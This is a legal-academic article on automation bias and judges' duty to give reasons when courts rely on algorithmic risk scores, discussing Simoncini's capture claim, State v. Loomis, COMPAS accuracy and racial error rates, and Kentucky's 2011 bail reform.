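# Automation bias and the judge's duty to give reasons when courts use algorithmic evaluations

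## The judge's duty to give reasons and the claim that a machine's evaluation takes it over

Courts in several countries now decide cases with an algorithmic evaluation in the file, meaning a score, classification, recommendation or draft that software has produced about the case. The most familiar kind comes from risk assessment instruments. These are checklists or statistical models that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. Other programs calculate average sentences for an offence or predict how a case will end, and since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 judges have also had software that can write passages of a judgment. In nearly all of these arrangements, the judge makes the final decision and may override the software by deciding differently from what it recommended.

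Court administrations adopt evaluation software mainly to reduce backlogs and to make decisions faster and more uniform. Critics, many of them constitutional lawyers, object that the judge's final decision can become a formality, signed without anyone having examined the case. Their objection draws on the law governing a judge's duty to give reasons and on psychological research, begun in aviation, into what people stop doing once a machine does part of their work. The evidence is divided on whether judges actually let the software's evaluation replace their own reasoning.

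### What the duty to give reasons requires

The duty to give reasons is the judge's obligation to state the facts, law and arguments that justify a decision. In several European languages, the resulting text is called the "motivation" (*motivazione* in Italian). The word also appears in English translations, where it does not refer to the judge's private motives.

The European Court of Human Rights has read a duty to give reasons into the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not mention reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union has done the same with the right to a fair trial in Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 111 of the Italian Constitution explicitly requires reasons for every judicial decision. It also allows appeals to the Court of Cassation on points of law against judgments and against measures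 that restrict personal liberty. The right to appeal depends on the duty to give reasons, since an appeal court can hardly find an error of law in a decision that explains nothing.

The European Court of Human Rights sets a modest minimum for the reasons a court must give. The court must answer the arguments that could change the outcome, but it may pass over the rest. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction had argued that the landlord's action came too late. The appeal court ruled against him without addressing this argument, and the Strasbourg court found a violation because the defence, if valid, would have ended the case. How much more a judge must write depends on the type of decision and on how judgments are usually drafted in that country. An appeal court may sometimes simply endorse the reasoning of the court below. Sparse reasons may even be enough where the convicted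 person attended every hearing and could work out why the court decided as it did.

Lawyers distinguish a formal from a substantive version of the duty. The European standard is the formal version, under which a reviewing court checks that reasons exist but not whether they are correct. Brazil and Mexico have adopted the substantive version, which requires the reasons themselves to be detailed and robust. Under Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure of 2015, a judge who cites a provision without explaining how it relates to the case has not given reasons.

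If a judge writes that the defendant scored "high" on an instrument and therefore presents a danger, a court that applies the formal duty may well accept that sentence as a reason, but a court that applies the substantive duty would want to know why a score computed from other people's records fits this defendant. The freedom to endorse a lower court's reasoning does little to justify relying on a bare score, because the lower court's reasoning is on paper and the appellant can attack it, while a bare score gives the parties no reasoning to examine. The formal duty still gives defendants some protection, because the judge must answer an argument that could change the outcome, such as a claim that the score rests on a wrong entry or that the developers built the instrument for a different population. This protects only defendants who know about the score and have a lawyer able to contest it.

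Writers on the subject usually say the duty serves three purposes. Reasons give a judgment legitimacy, because judges, who are often unelected, can use them to show that they ruled on the law and not on personal preference. They make the decision transparent, so that the losing party can judge whether an appeal is worth the cost. They also make the judge accountable. A judge who must write for critical readers has an incentive to deliberate more and trust first impressions less, and may notice that a ground is missing when trying to put it into words.

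An algorithmic evaluation can interfere with the judge's duty to give reasons. If a private company built the instrument on unrepresentative data, it is harder to say that the law alone decided the case. If nobody in the courtroom understands how the software weighs its inputs, the judge cannot explain that part of the decision. A judge who relies on the evaluation can also point to the machine when asked who is responsible. The extent of the harm depends on how the judge uses the evaluation. Copying a score into the judgment does far more harm than weighing it against the case file and then writing one's own reasons.

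The duty to give reasons requires judges to state grounds that justify the outcome, but no generally accepted rule obliges them to disclose what actually led them to it. A judge can therefore follow an algorithm's score and write a judgment that never mentions it.

### Automation bias, anchoring and distrust of algorithms

The psychological half of the critics' case is older than the legal half. Kazim and Tomlinson trace it to research on cockpit crews in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023). They take their definition from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described people using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking for other evidence, when other information should count.

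Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, an instrument might attribute a namesake's convictions to a defendant, and the judge might refuse bail because of the resulting score even though the correct record is in the file. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If an instrument has no item for recent threats, for instance, a defendant who made threats last week might get a low score, and the judge might never ask about them. Researchers have tied commission errors to systems that recommend an action and omission errors to systems that raise an alarm. A risk score does both, since judges can read a high score as advice to detain and a low one as an all-clear. Omission errors are probably harder to find afterwards, because the record does not show the questions that nobody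 asked.

Accurate output can also do harm. Kazim and Tomlinson describe officials who rely on one correct piece of information and overlook the rest of the file, or who use a recommendation for a type of decision its designers did not intend. They match these failures to faults for which English courts already quash officials' decisions: ignoring a relevant consideration, surrendering discretion to a fixed rule, and failing to inquire into the facts. When they wrote, no court had applied those principles to automation bias. They discuss administrative rather than judicial decisions, but a judge's written reasons ought to reveal the same faults.

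Researchers have not settled how common automation bias is. A 2012 review of 74 papers called it fairly robust across fields, while three Dutch experiments in 2020 and 2021 found no extra deference to an algorithm. Kazim and Tomlinson cautiously conclude that the fact that an official works with software does not by itself show that the official is biased towards it.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with algorithmic bias, which is a defect in the software, such as a score that overstates risk for one ethnic group. Automation bias affects the person who reads the score, and it can cause harm even when the software treats all groups alike.

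Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have already seen to pull their later estimates towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. It can happen without a machine, since a prosecutor's demand for eight years can raise a sentence just as a computed figure can. To distinguish anchoring from automation bias, researchers can give two groups the same number and tell one that it came from software and the other that it came from a person. The Dutch experiments used this design. If both groups move equally far towards the number, anchoring or ordinary respect for advice is enough to explain the result. To reduce anchoring, a court could have judges note a provisional view before they see any figure, whatever its source. Showing judges how and where the particular instrument fails would be a better response to automation bias.

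People can also rely too little on a system after seeing it make a mistake, which Cofone (2021), in *AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, calls "algorithmic aversion". He points out that a prediction is of little use if judges routinely ignore it. In his account, a court needs the right amount of deference. He nonetheless holds that people lean markedly towards overtrust, and that overtrust may be the worse fault because it can blur the distinction between a judge who uses software and a judge whom software has replaced. He bases his claim about this tendency on earlier scholarship about people and machines, and offers no data on judges.

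The same court, and even the same judge, can trust some algorithmic recommendations too little and others too much. A court that overrides half of all recommendations may still accept the other half without examining them. A high override rate therefore does not show that automation bias is absent, although it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software decides everything.

### The capture claim

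Andrea Simoncini, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Florence, gave the critics' objection a general form in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* ("The unconstitutional algorithm", 2019). Once an automatic system enters a human decision process, he writes, it "tends, over time, to capture the decision itself". He makes this claim when discussing non-exclusivity, the legal principle that an automated evaluation may support a decision but may not be its only basis. He considers the principle wholly ineffective against what he calls the overwhelming practical force of the algorithm.

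Simoncini attributes this capture to practical convenience, not to the system's scientific soundness or technical reliability. An automated evaluation relieves the decision-maker of the work of examining the case and giving reasons, which he calls the "burden of motivation" (in English in the Italian text). It also lets the decision-maker present the result as scientific or neutral, which gives it an authority that Simoncini thinks is unfounded. He takes the idea of the default option, the choice that stands unless somebody makes the effort to choose otherwise, from the theory of nudging, which the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein made popular. A judge can depart from the suggestion, but doing so takes considerable effort and carries considerable risk. Simoncini illustrates the risk with the example of a doctor who contradicts a diagnostic machine.

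Simoncini adds that a defendant who suspects the judge decided on the score alone would have to prove it, and the judge can always reply that the algorithm merely helped and that he came to agree with it on his own. Lawyers call this a *probatio diabolica*, a proof that is impossible in practice. As a partial answer, Simoncini proposes that courts treat non-exclusivity as satisfied only where the human decision-maker can give his own reasons for following the evaluation, or can at least supply information about its logic. The first half makes the duty to give reasons the test of whether capture has happened. The second half seems too generous, because a judge could correctly explain how an instrument weighs age and prior arrests without knowing whether the result suits the defendant.

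In the same pages, Simoncini suggests that legal presumptions are precursors of automated prediction. Italian law once presumed certain people to be dangerous, including offenders whom a court had found incapable of understanding or controlling their acts. The Constitutional Court accepted that presumption in 1972, but a 1986 statute instead required judges to assess dangerousness in each case. Such a presumption binds the judge openly, in a text that a parliament can repeal and a constitutional court can strike down. A risk score is not binding, so if it settles cases anyway, the new problem is that there is no binding rule to repeal.

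Simoncini (2023), in *Il linguaggio dell’intelligenza artificiale e la tutela costituzionale dei diritti*, returns to the claim and applies it to a judge. In theory, this judge reads the documents, hears the witnesses, and keeps the software's profile of the defendant separate from everything else. Simoncini then imagines the same judge with a long backlog, performance indicators to meet and many near-identical cases. The judge remains the formal author of each decision, but the machine's suggestion increasingly determines its substance. Simoncini compares this to satellite navigation, where the driver may leave the route at any moment but hardly ever does. He also gives more weight to liability than in 2019. Doctors and bank managers already have to consider the consequences of going against the system, and he expects the same for judges. One of his examples is a bank manager who needs a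 superior's permission to make a loan that goes against the automated profile.

Neither article offers measurements, such as counts of judgments or a comparison of a court before and after it acquired the software, so the claim remains a plausible prediction. The satnav analogy understates the risk of uncorrected error in one way and overstates it in another. A driver on a bad route soon sits in traffic and learns from it, but a judge who detains someone on a mistaken high score gets no such correction, because the detained person has no chance to show that he would have behaved if released. However, courts have lawyers who are paid to argue for a different decision and higher courts that can review it, while a driver has neither safeguard.

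### Four propositions that evidence can test

The capture claim bundles several propositions together, and some could be true while others are false.

The claim depends on following a recommendation being less work than examining it. If so, the adherence rate, which is the share of decisions that match the recommendation whether or not it caused them, should rise when judges have more cases and less time. It is easy to believe that following saves work on a sentencing judgment that takes days to write, but this is less obvious for a bail hearing of a few minutes, where there is little work to save. Software can also add work. If the evaluation arrives as one more long report, a hurried judge may leave it unread, so time pressure could lead judges to ignore the evaluation as easily as to follow it.

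The claim requires that departing from the score expose the judge to blame, but this exposure is uneven. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the press reports that the defendant has committed a new violent offence, anyone can find the departure on the record, whereas a judge who detains a defendant despite a low score will rarely learn that it was a mistake. If fear of blame drives judges' decisions, they should therefore override the score often to detain and rarely to release. Roughly equal numbers in both directions would count against that explanation. Rules also matter, because a statute that requires written reasons only from judges who depart from the score makes departing more work than following it.

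The number also has to look neutral. Experiments test this directly when they vary only whether an evaluation is labelled as human or machine. The texts of judgments give a rougher indication, since judges may call a score objective or treat it as one opinion among several. The appearance of neutrality can fade. The Dutch researchers thought that civil servants in their last experiment trusted the algorithm less because of a recent scandal, in which the tax authority had used nationality, among other criteria, to select benefit claimants for scrutiny.

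Finally, for the claim to hold, the written reasons have to shrink until they amount to a citation of the score. Anyone with access to a court's judgments can check whether the judge still names facts about the person, answers the defence, and explains why the score fits. There are many judgments to check, but they can mislead. A judge may write full reasons for a decision that the score had settled, since judges need not disclose what influenced them, and a three-line judgment may come from a court where judges wrote three lines long before they had any software. Short reasons are therefore weak evidence unless they can be compared with judgments from before the court began using the instrument.

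Simoncini describes a tendency that grows, so all four propositions have to hold over time. A single experiment cannot show growth. If judges in a court followed a new instrument for some months and then drifted back to their old habits, that would be evidence against his claim.

### Adherence, effect and followed errors: an invented example

Much of the dispute about courts and software comes from people quoting different measures. In an invented example, a judge hears 100 bail cases, and a tool recommends release or detention in each one. An observer knows the right answer in every case, which nobody in a real court does. The tool is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The judge sees the recommendations and follows 68 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Without the tool, the judge's decisions in the same cases would have matched 69 of the right recommendations and 7 of the wrong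 ones.

The adherence rate is 80%, because the judge's decisions match the tool's recommendations in 80 of 100 cases, 68 where the recommendation is right and 12 where it is wrong. This rate overstates the tool's influence, since 76 decisions would have matched without it. The tool's effect is the difference between the decisions the judge makes with the evaluation and those the judge would have made without it. Measured in total matches, that difference is 4 cases, which understates the effect on errors. The judge now follows 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, 5 more than unaided judgment would have matched, so the share of the tool's errors that become the court's errors rises from 35% to 60%.

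Neither of the first two figures can reveal automation bias, as a second imaginary judge shows. This judge starts from the same position and, with the tool, follows 73 of the right recommendations and 7 of the wrong ones.

| | Without the tool | First judge, with the tool | Second judge, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches right recommendations (of 80) | 69 | 68 | 73 |
| Matches wrong recommendations (of 20) | 7 | 12 | 7 |
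| Adherence rate | – | 80% | 80% |
| Effect of the tool (change in matches) | – | +4 | +4 |
| Excess of followed errors | – | 5 in 20 | 0 in 20 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 76 | 86 |

Both judges have an adherence rate of 80%, and for both the tool adds 4 matches. The second judge uses the tool as a court would intend, taking good advice and resisting bad advice, and gets 4 more cases right. The first judge gets 6 more wrong. Neither measure can distinguish the two judges, because adherence includes agreement that would have occurred without the tool, and the overall effect adds useful and harmful influence together. Automation bias means following the machine when other information should have counted, so it can be measured only where the recommendation was wrong, and only by comparison with what the judge would have decided alone. The first judge's raw count of 12 such mistakes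 would overstate the bias, since the judge would have made 7 of them unaided.

Even the excess of followed errors needs careful interpretation, because anyone who sensibly relies on a good instrument will accept a few of its mistakes along with its correct results, and the trade may be worthwhile. This does not excuse the first judge, who followed one fewer of the right recommendations than before. A researcher would also still need the comparison with a human source to show that the influence came from the machine as such, rather than from the presence of any number in the same place.

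Courts seldom provide the data this calculation needs. A judge cannot decide the same case twice with a fresh mind, so researchers have to compare similar cases decided with and without the tool, ideally assigned at random. It is even harder to know which recommendations were wrong. Researchers can observe whether a released defendant returns to court, but not whether a detained one would have, and for the length of a prison sentence there may be no right answer to compare with. Researchers therefore tend to be able to calculate little more than an adherence rate from ordinary court records.

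## State v. Loomis: a risk score in sentencing and the written warning to judges

In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the best-known case on risk scores in sentencing. A judge had sent Loomis to prison, citing his risk score among the reasons for refusing him probation. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the court that a sentencing judge may consider such a score but may not let it determine the sentence. To enforce this limit, the court ordered that a written warning accompany the score and that judges name other factors that support the sentence.

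### The charges, the report and the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse charged Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting and said he had driven the car. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin allows the judge to consider them when choosing a sentence within the maximum for the admitted offences. For Loomis, that maximum was seventeen and a half years.

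The state's Department of Corrections attached a COMPAS risk assessment to its presentence report on Loomis. A private company, Northpointe (now equivant), built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. One part of the assessment covered needs such as housing and drug treatment. The other showed three bars, on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The department wrote in the same report that risk scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the three high scores as factors in choosing the sentence.

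Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment suggested that Loomis was very likely to reoffend. He also held the shooting charges against Loomis because he found the prosecution's account more consistent with the facts. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

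Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a sentencing court does not know how COMPAS compares a defendant with other people, or even whether those people live in Wisconsin. Horne refused the request. He said he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

### Three due process arguments

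Loomis argued on appeal that any use of the risk scores at sentencing violated his right to due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

Loomis argued first that nobody could check the score. Wisconsin defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Northpointe treats the COMPAS formula as a trade secret. The court answered that Loomis could at least check the information used to calculate the score. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including twelve arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole. He had the same copy as the judge and could argue that other information proved the score wrong. That answer covers only mistakes in the data. A defendant who agrees that he has twelve arrests still cannot argue that the formula gives arrests too much weight.

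Loomis also argued that using a score based on other people's records violated his right to an individual sentence. The court accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. It quoted the department's guidance, under which a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even without a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. It held that a sentence remains individual if the score is only one factor among several.

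The last argument concerned gender. Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often on average. They disagreed on whether COMPAS counts being male as a risk factor or only compares men with other men, and nobody in court could settle this because the tool's workings were a trade secret. The court held that using gender makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not have to decide whether a distinction between the sexes can be accurate and still unlawful.

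### What the court allowed and what it required

The court upheld the sentence and limited the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a risk score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may treat it as one relevant factor, but not the determinative one, in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They may also consider it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison and when setting the conditions of probation or supervision.

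These rules are hard to apply together. A judge may use the score to help decide whether an offender is too dangerous for supervision in the community, but not to decide whether to send the offender to prison. A judge who rules out supervision on that ground has usually also chosen prison. Horne had cited the score when ruling out probation. The court found no violation because, in its view, he had given the score "little or no weight".

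Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written notice of these limits. The notice should also tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as likely to reoffend.
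- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Users must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the Department of Corrections to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted the notice updated as new evidence appeared. It also required judges to explain the factors other than the score that "independently support the sentence imposed". Simoncini reads the ruling as a version of non-exclusivity.

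Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack objected that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that considering a score means weighing it with other factors, while relying on it means depending on it, which would violate due process. Her distinction makes sense, but a judge who relied on the score could easily describe the decision in the same words as one who had only considered it.

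Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required the sentencing judge to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant. She also thought her colleagues had been wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", since the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers at the hearing how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

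### Criticism of the warning

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicts that the written notice will do little to change how judges read a score. The notice encourages judges to doubt the score but doesn't specify how much. Its sentence about minority offenders cites no study or error rate, so two careful judges could discount the same score by very different amounts. The comment also doubts that most judges could understand the tool if they tried, and cites Abrahamson's remarks about the supreme court itself.

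The comment adds that judges are under pressure to use the scores. The Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws, endorses sentencing based on such evidence, and some states require risk assessments. A judge who sees a higher score than expected may also raise the sentence without noticing, through anchoring. The comment favors excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting them until more studies exist. The company, equivant, was more pleased with the ruling. Its announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, said that the state could continue to use COMPAS to aid judges, though it also quoted the court's condition that they use it properly.

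The Harvard comment has no data on judges who received the warning, so its prediction is an inference from general research on how people treat numbers and expert advice. Researchers could test the prediction by giving judges the same file with and without the warning.

A book chapter, *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), argues that a judge's discretion cannot make up for a doubtful score. If the tool predicts better than judges do, those who override it will make more mistakes, and if it predicts worse, courts should not use it. This argument is too simple, because a judge may know something about the defendant that the software doesn't take into account. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, gives expressions of remorse as an example, but adds that judges also react to irrelevant things such as demeanour.

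The chapter argues more convincingly that some of the facts COMPAS uses, such as school grades and the company a person keeps, should have no weight in a decision to imprison someone. Few people expect their choice of friends to affect a criminal sentence. A judge who agrees with the chapter cannot remove the effect of these facts from the score, because it is a single number produced by a secret formula. Giving the whole score less weight does not solve the problem, because that also discounts prior convictions.

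### How COMPAS works and how well it predicts

COMPAS seems to be a fairly simple statistical tool. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organisation ProPublica, that Northpointe's COMPAS draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Some concern arrests. Others ask whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal". None asks about race. Not every answer is used in the risk scores, which the company says depend largely on criminal history.

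The company has not published the weights. Researchers have tried to reconstruct the formula, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it appears to be roughly linear, multiplying each factor by a fixed weight and adding the results. They find that most current risk tools use similar, older statistical methods rather than machine learning. In her concurrence, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. A judge could find all four facts in an ordinary case file. The bar charts may therefore look like new scientific evidence but add little to what the judge already knows.

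Researchers usually express a tool's accuracy as an AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counted as half. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a tool that always ranked such pairs correctly would give 1.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take their figures from two earlier systematic reviews. For six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.50 is chance. Given 100 pairs of people, each with one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, these tools would rank about 64 to 73 pairs correctly. For sentencing tools, studies with more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. Including smaller studies widens the range to between 0.42, which is worse than chance, and 0.82.

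A tool with an AUC of 0.7 contains information, but a sentencing judge has to assess one defendant rather than rank a pair. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a developer halved every estimated probability of reoffending. A judge therefore cannot use it to determine how likely a person with a "high" score is to reoffend. Researchers have to check calibration for that, meaning whether about 30% of the people with an estimated risk of 30% actually reoffend, and few validation studies report it.

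The difference matters most for violent crime, which is rare. In Broward County, Florida, Angwin and colleagues found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so within two years. A judge who hears "high risk of violence" may well assume the figure is much higher.

### The dispute over racial error rates

Angwin and colleagues obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges in the next two years. COMPAS was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but it more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated the risk of white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labeled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labeled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7%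 of white defendants lower risk.

Northpointe rejected the analysis. According to Humerick's *Reprogramming Fairness* (2020), the company claims that COMPAS predicts reoffending accurately regardless of race. Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) concluded that the dispute was really about what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

An invented example shows how both sides' figures can be correct. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do. In the first group, 60 of 100 people have a high score. Of the 56 who do not reoffend, 24 (43%) have a high score. In the second group, only 20 of 100 people have a high score. Of the 72 who do not reoffend, 8 (11%) have a high score. A high score means the same in both groups, as the company says it should, yet people who do not reoffend are about four times as likely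 to have one if they are in the first group. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot in general satisfy both ideas of fairness. The recorded rates also depend on whom the police arrest, because both sides count new charges or arrests, not crimes.

The court's warning that studies have "raised questions" gives a judge almost none of this. A judge cannot learn from it whether a high score for a Black defendant deserves less weight than the same score for a white defendant, and any such adjustment would raise legal problems of its own.

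### Whether standard sentences satisfy the court

The duty to name independent factors is stricter than the notice, since the judge has to state something about the case. But a judge who had simply followed the score could still comply easily. Wisconsin judges must already discuss the gravity of the offence, the offender's character and the need to protect the public, and a judge can find something to say about each in any criminal case.

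The other factors may also overlap with the score. Horne cited Loomis's criminal history and his record under supervision, but COMPAS had already counted his arrests and his returns to custody. A judge can follow a score and then cite the facts behind it as if they confirmed it separately. The usual factors also support a range of sentences. The seriousness of Loomis's offences did not require six years in prison instead of five, so if the score had led Horne to add a year, he could have given the same reasons for either sentence.

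The opinions suggest a reply, that an appeal court has only the stated reasons to review. Wisconsin's appeal courts can set aside a sentence if the judge did not explain the reasoning behind it. Roggensack wrote that they use the judge's account of the factors to determine whether the judge exercised discretion properly. They worked under the same limit before risk scores existed. The requirement at least rules out a sentence that rests on the score alone, and it gives the defence a list of facts to dispute. Abrahamson's version would make it harder for judges to rely on stock wording, because they would have to explain how the tool's weaknesses bear on the particular defendant. Some would no doubt still paste in the five warnings.

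The reply is sound but incomplete, because Wisconsin's standard of review strongly favours upholding the sentence. Appeal courts presume that the sentence is reasonable, and a defendant who claims that the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. In Loomis's case, the supreme court accepted Horne's later statement that the score had made no difference. But Horne was defending his own sentence, so he was hardly a neutral witness, and if the score had anchored his judgment, he would not have known it.

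Horne may still have been right. He thought Loomis had probably taken part in a shooting, which is reason enough for a severe sentence. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. The case is therefore weak evidence that risk scores determine judges' decisions.

Other American courts have focused on the judge's explanation. Valsecchi (2023), in *Il nuovo volto della discrezionalità giudiziaria* ("The new face of judicial discretion"), examines state rulings since 2008 on risk tools in sentencing, including some made after *Loomis*. Only a few are based on due process. In most, the appeals court asks whether the judge abused their discretion by basing the sentence partly on the score.

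### Paul Zilly's sentence

Judges rarely say what they would have done without a risk score, but James Babler of Barron County, Wisconsin, did, as Angwin and colleagues reported. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and the defence agreed to a plea deal. At the hearing in February 2013, Babler looked at Zilly's COMPAS results, which showed a high risk of violence and a medium risk of general reoffending, and called them "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

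Zilly's public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and did not like the idea of a decision based on COMPAS alone. In November 2013 Babler reduced the prison term to 18 months. He said that without COMPAS he would probably have given "one year, six months" in the first place.

By Babler's own estimate, the score had lengthened the prison term by a third. The score does not explain the whole sentence, because even without it he would have gone beyond the year in jail that the prosecutor wanted. Babler was also reconstructing his thinking nine months later, just after hearing the tool's inventor criticise its use, so his estimate of six months may be too high or too low. But his admission deserves more weight than Horne's denial, because it gave Babler a reason to change his own sentence,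 while the denial helped to keep Horne's in place.

Under the rules the supreme court announced three years later, Babler should not have added those six months, because a score may not determine the severity of a sentence. He could still have met the requirement to cite independent factors by pointing to the thefts and Zilly's relapse into drug use, which support two years about as well as 18 months. An appeal court could not have told from those reasons that the score had added six months. The rules also give a judge in Babler's position little incentive to mention the score's effect.

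John Hurley, who handled most pretrial release hearings in Broward County, told ProPublica that COMPAS scores had helped him when he was new but that he had not relied on them for a couple of years. The tool's effect cannot be measured from judges' statements about whether they relied on it. Wisconsin stopped attaching the scores to presentence reports while Loomis's case was before the supreme court. Comparing sentences from that period with earlier ones would provide better evidence than any judge's recollection.

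## Kentucky's bail law: a recommended outcome and a duty to explain departures

In 2011, Kentucky's legislature attached a recommended outcome to risk scores, five years before Wisconsin's supreme court attached a warning to them. Under the Kentucky law, judges should release arrested people rated low or moderate risk without asking them for money, and a judge who decides otherwise has to give a reason. Kentucky's court records cover every felony and misdemeanour case in the state, so researchers could measure how closely judges followed the recommendation.

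### What House Bill 463 changed

Kentucky has used some form of pretrial risk assessment since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011 it was a checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, which the state's pretrial agency had built from its own court data. Each answer added points, and a total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Most questions were about criminal history, such as missed court dates and pending cases. Others were about the current charge or whether the defendant had a verified address and a means of support.

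Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer also told the judge the defendant's risk level, but not the points, and before June 2011 did not have to mention the risk level. The judge set bail in a few minutes. The judge could require money bail, which the defendant has to post before leaving jail. The lenient alternatives were release on recognizance, which is a promise to return to court, and an unsecured bond, where the defendant owes money only after breaking that promise.

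House Bill 463 was a criminal justice law of about 150 pages, passed after a decade of sharp growth in the state's incarcerated population. The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 463* record shows votes of 97 to 2 in the House and 38 to 0 in the Senate. The bail rules took effect on 8 June 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) explains that they changed the phone call in two ways. The call now had to include the defendant's risk level, and a low or moderate level came with a recommendation of release without money bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation.

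*Pretrial release and bail options*, a section added to the Kentucky Revised Statutes in 2011, requires the court to consider whether the defendant may flee, miss trial or endanger the public. If the risk is low, the court "shall" order release on recognizance or an unsecured bond. If the risk is moderate, the court must order the same kind of release but also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug tests.

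The 2011 wording of this section uses the checklist's terms "low" and "moderate" but does not mention the checklist. By 2014 the Kentucky Revised Statutes required courts to consider the pretrial risk assessment when judging these risks. Under both versions, the court itself decides whether the defendant is low risk. A judge who thinks a low scorer is dangerous can therefore say that the presumption of release does not apply, which is legally easier than admitting to an exception.

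### How short the reason could be

The 2011 section gives defendants who stay in jail a credit of $100 a day towards their bail, so someone with bail of $1,000 gets out after ten days. A court can refuse the credit to a defendant it considers a flight risk or a danger, but must then give its reasons in a written order. The section does not require written reasons for the earlier decision to demand money from a low-risk or moderate-risk defendant. The Kentucky Revised Statutes are stricter for certain drug charges where a conviction would normally lead to probation, and require a written order from any judge who refuses pretrial release.

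The legislature amended the bill to let judges make exceptions for flight risk or danger and, in the same amendment, to require them to document why. The bill's sponsor filed the amendment on the day of the House vote.

Albright reports that at the first bail decision, a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". This phrase repeats the legal test without naming any fact about the defendant. It would be unlikely to satisfy a court that applies the substantive version of the duty to give reasons, and even a court that applies the formal version might be unsure what to review. A 2015 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly proposed a higher standard for the drug charges, requiring clear and convincing evidence of flight risk or danger, and reasons "specific to the defendant".

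### Who has to explain

Judges had to give reasons only when they departed from the recommendation. A judge who had considered the case and disagreed therefore had to explain the decision, while a judge who had not thought about the case could follow the recommendation without explanation.

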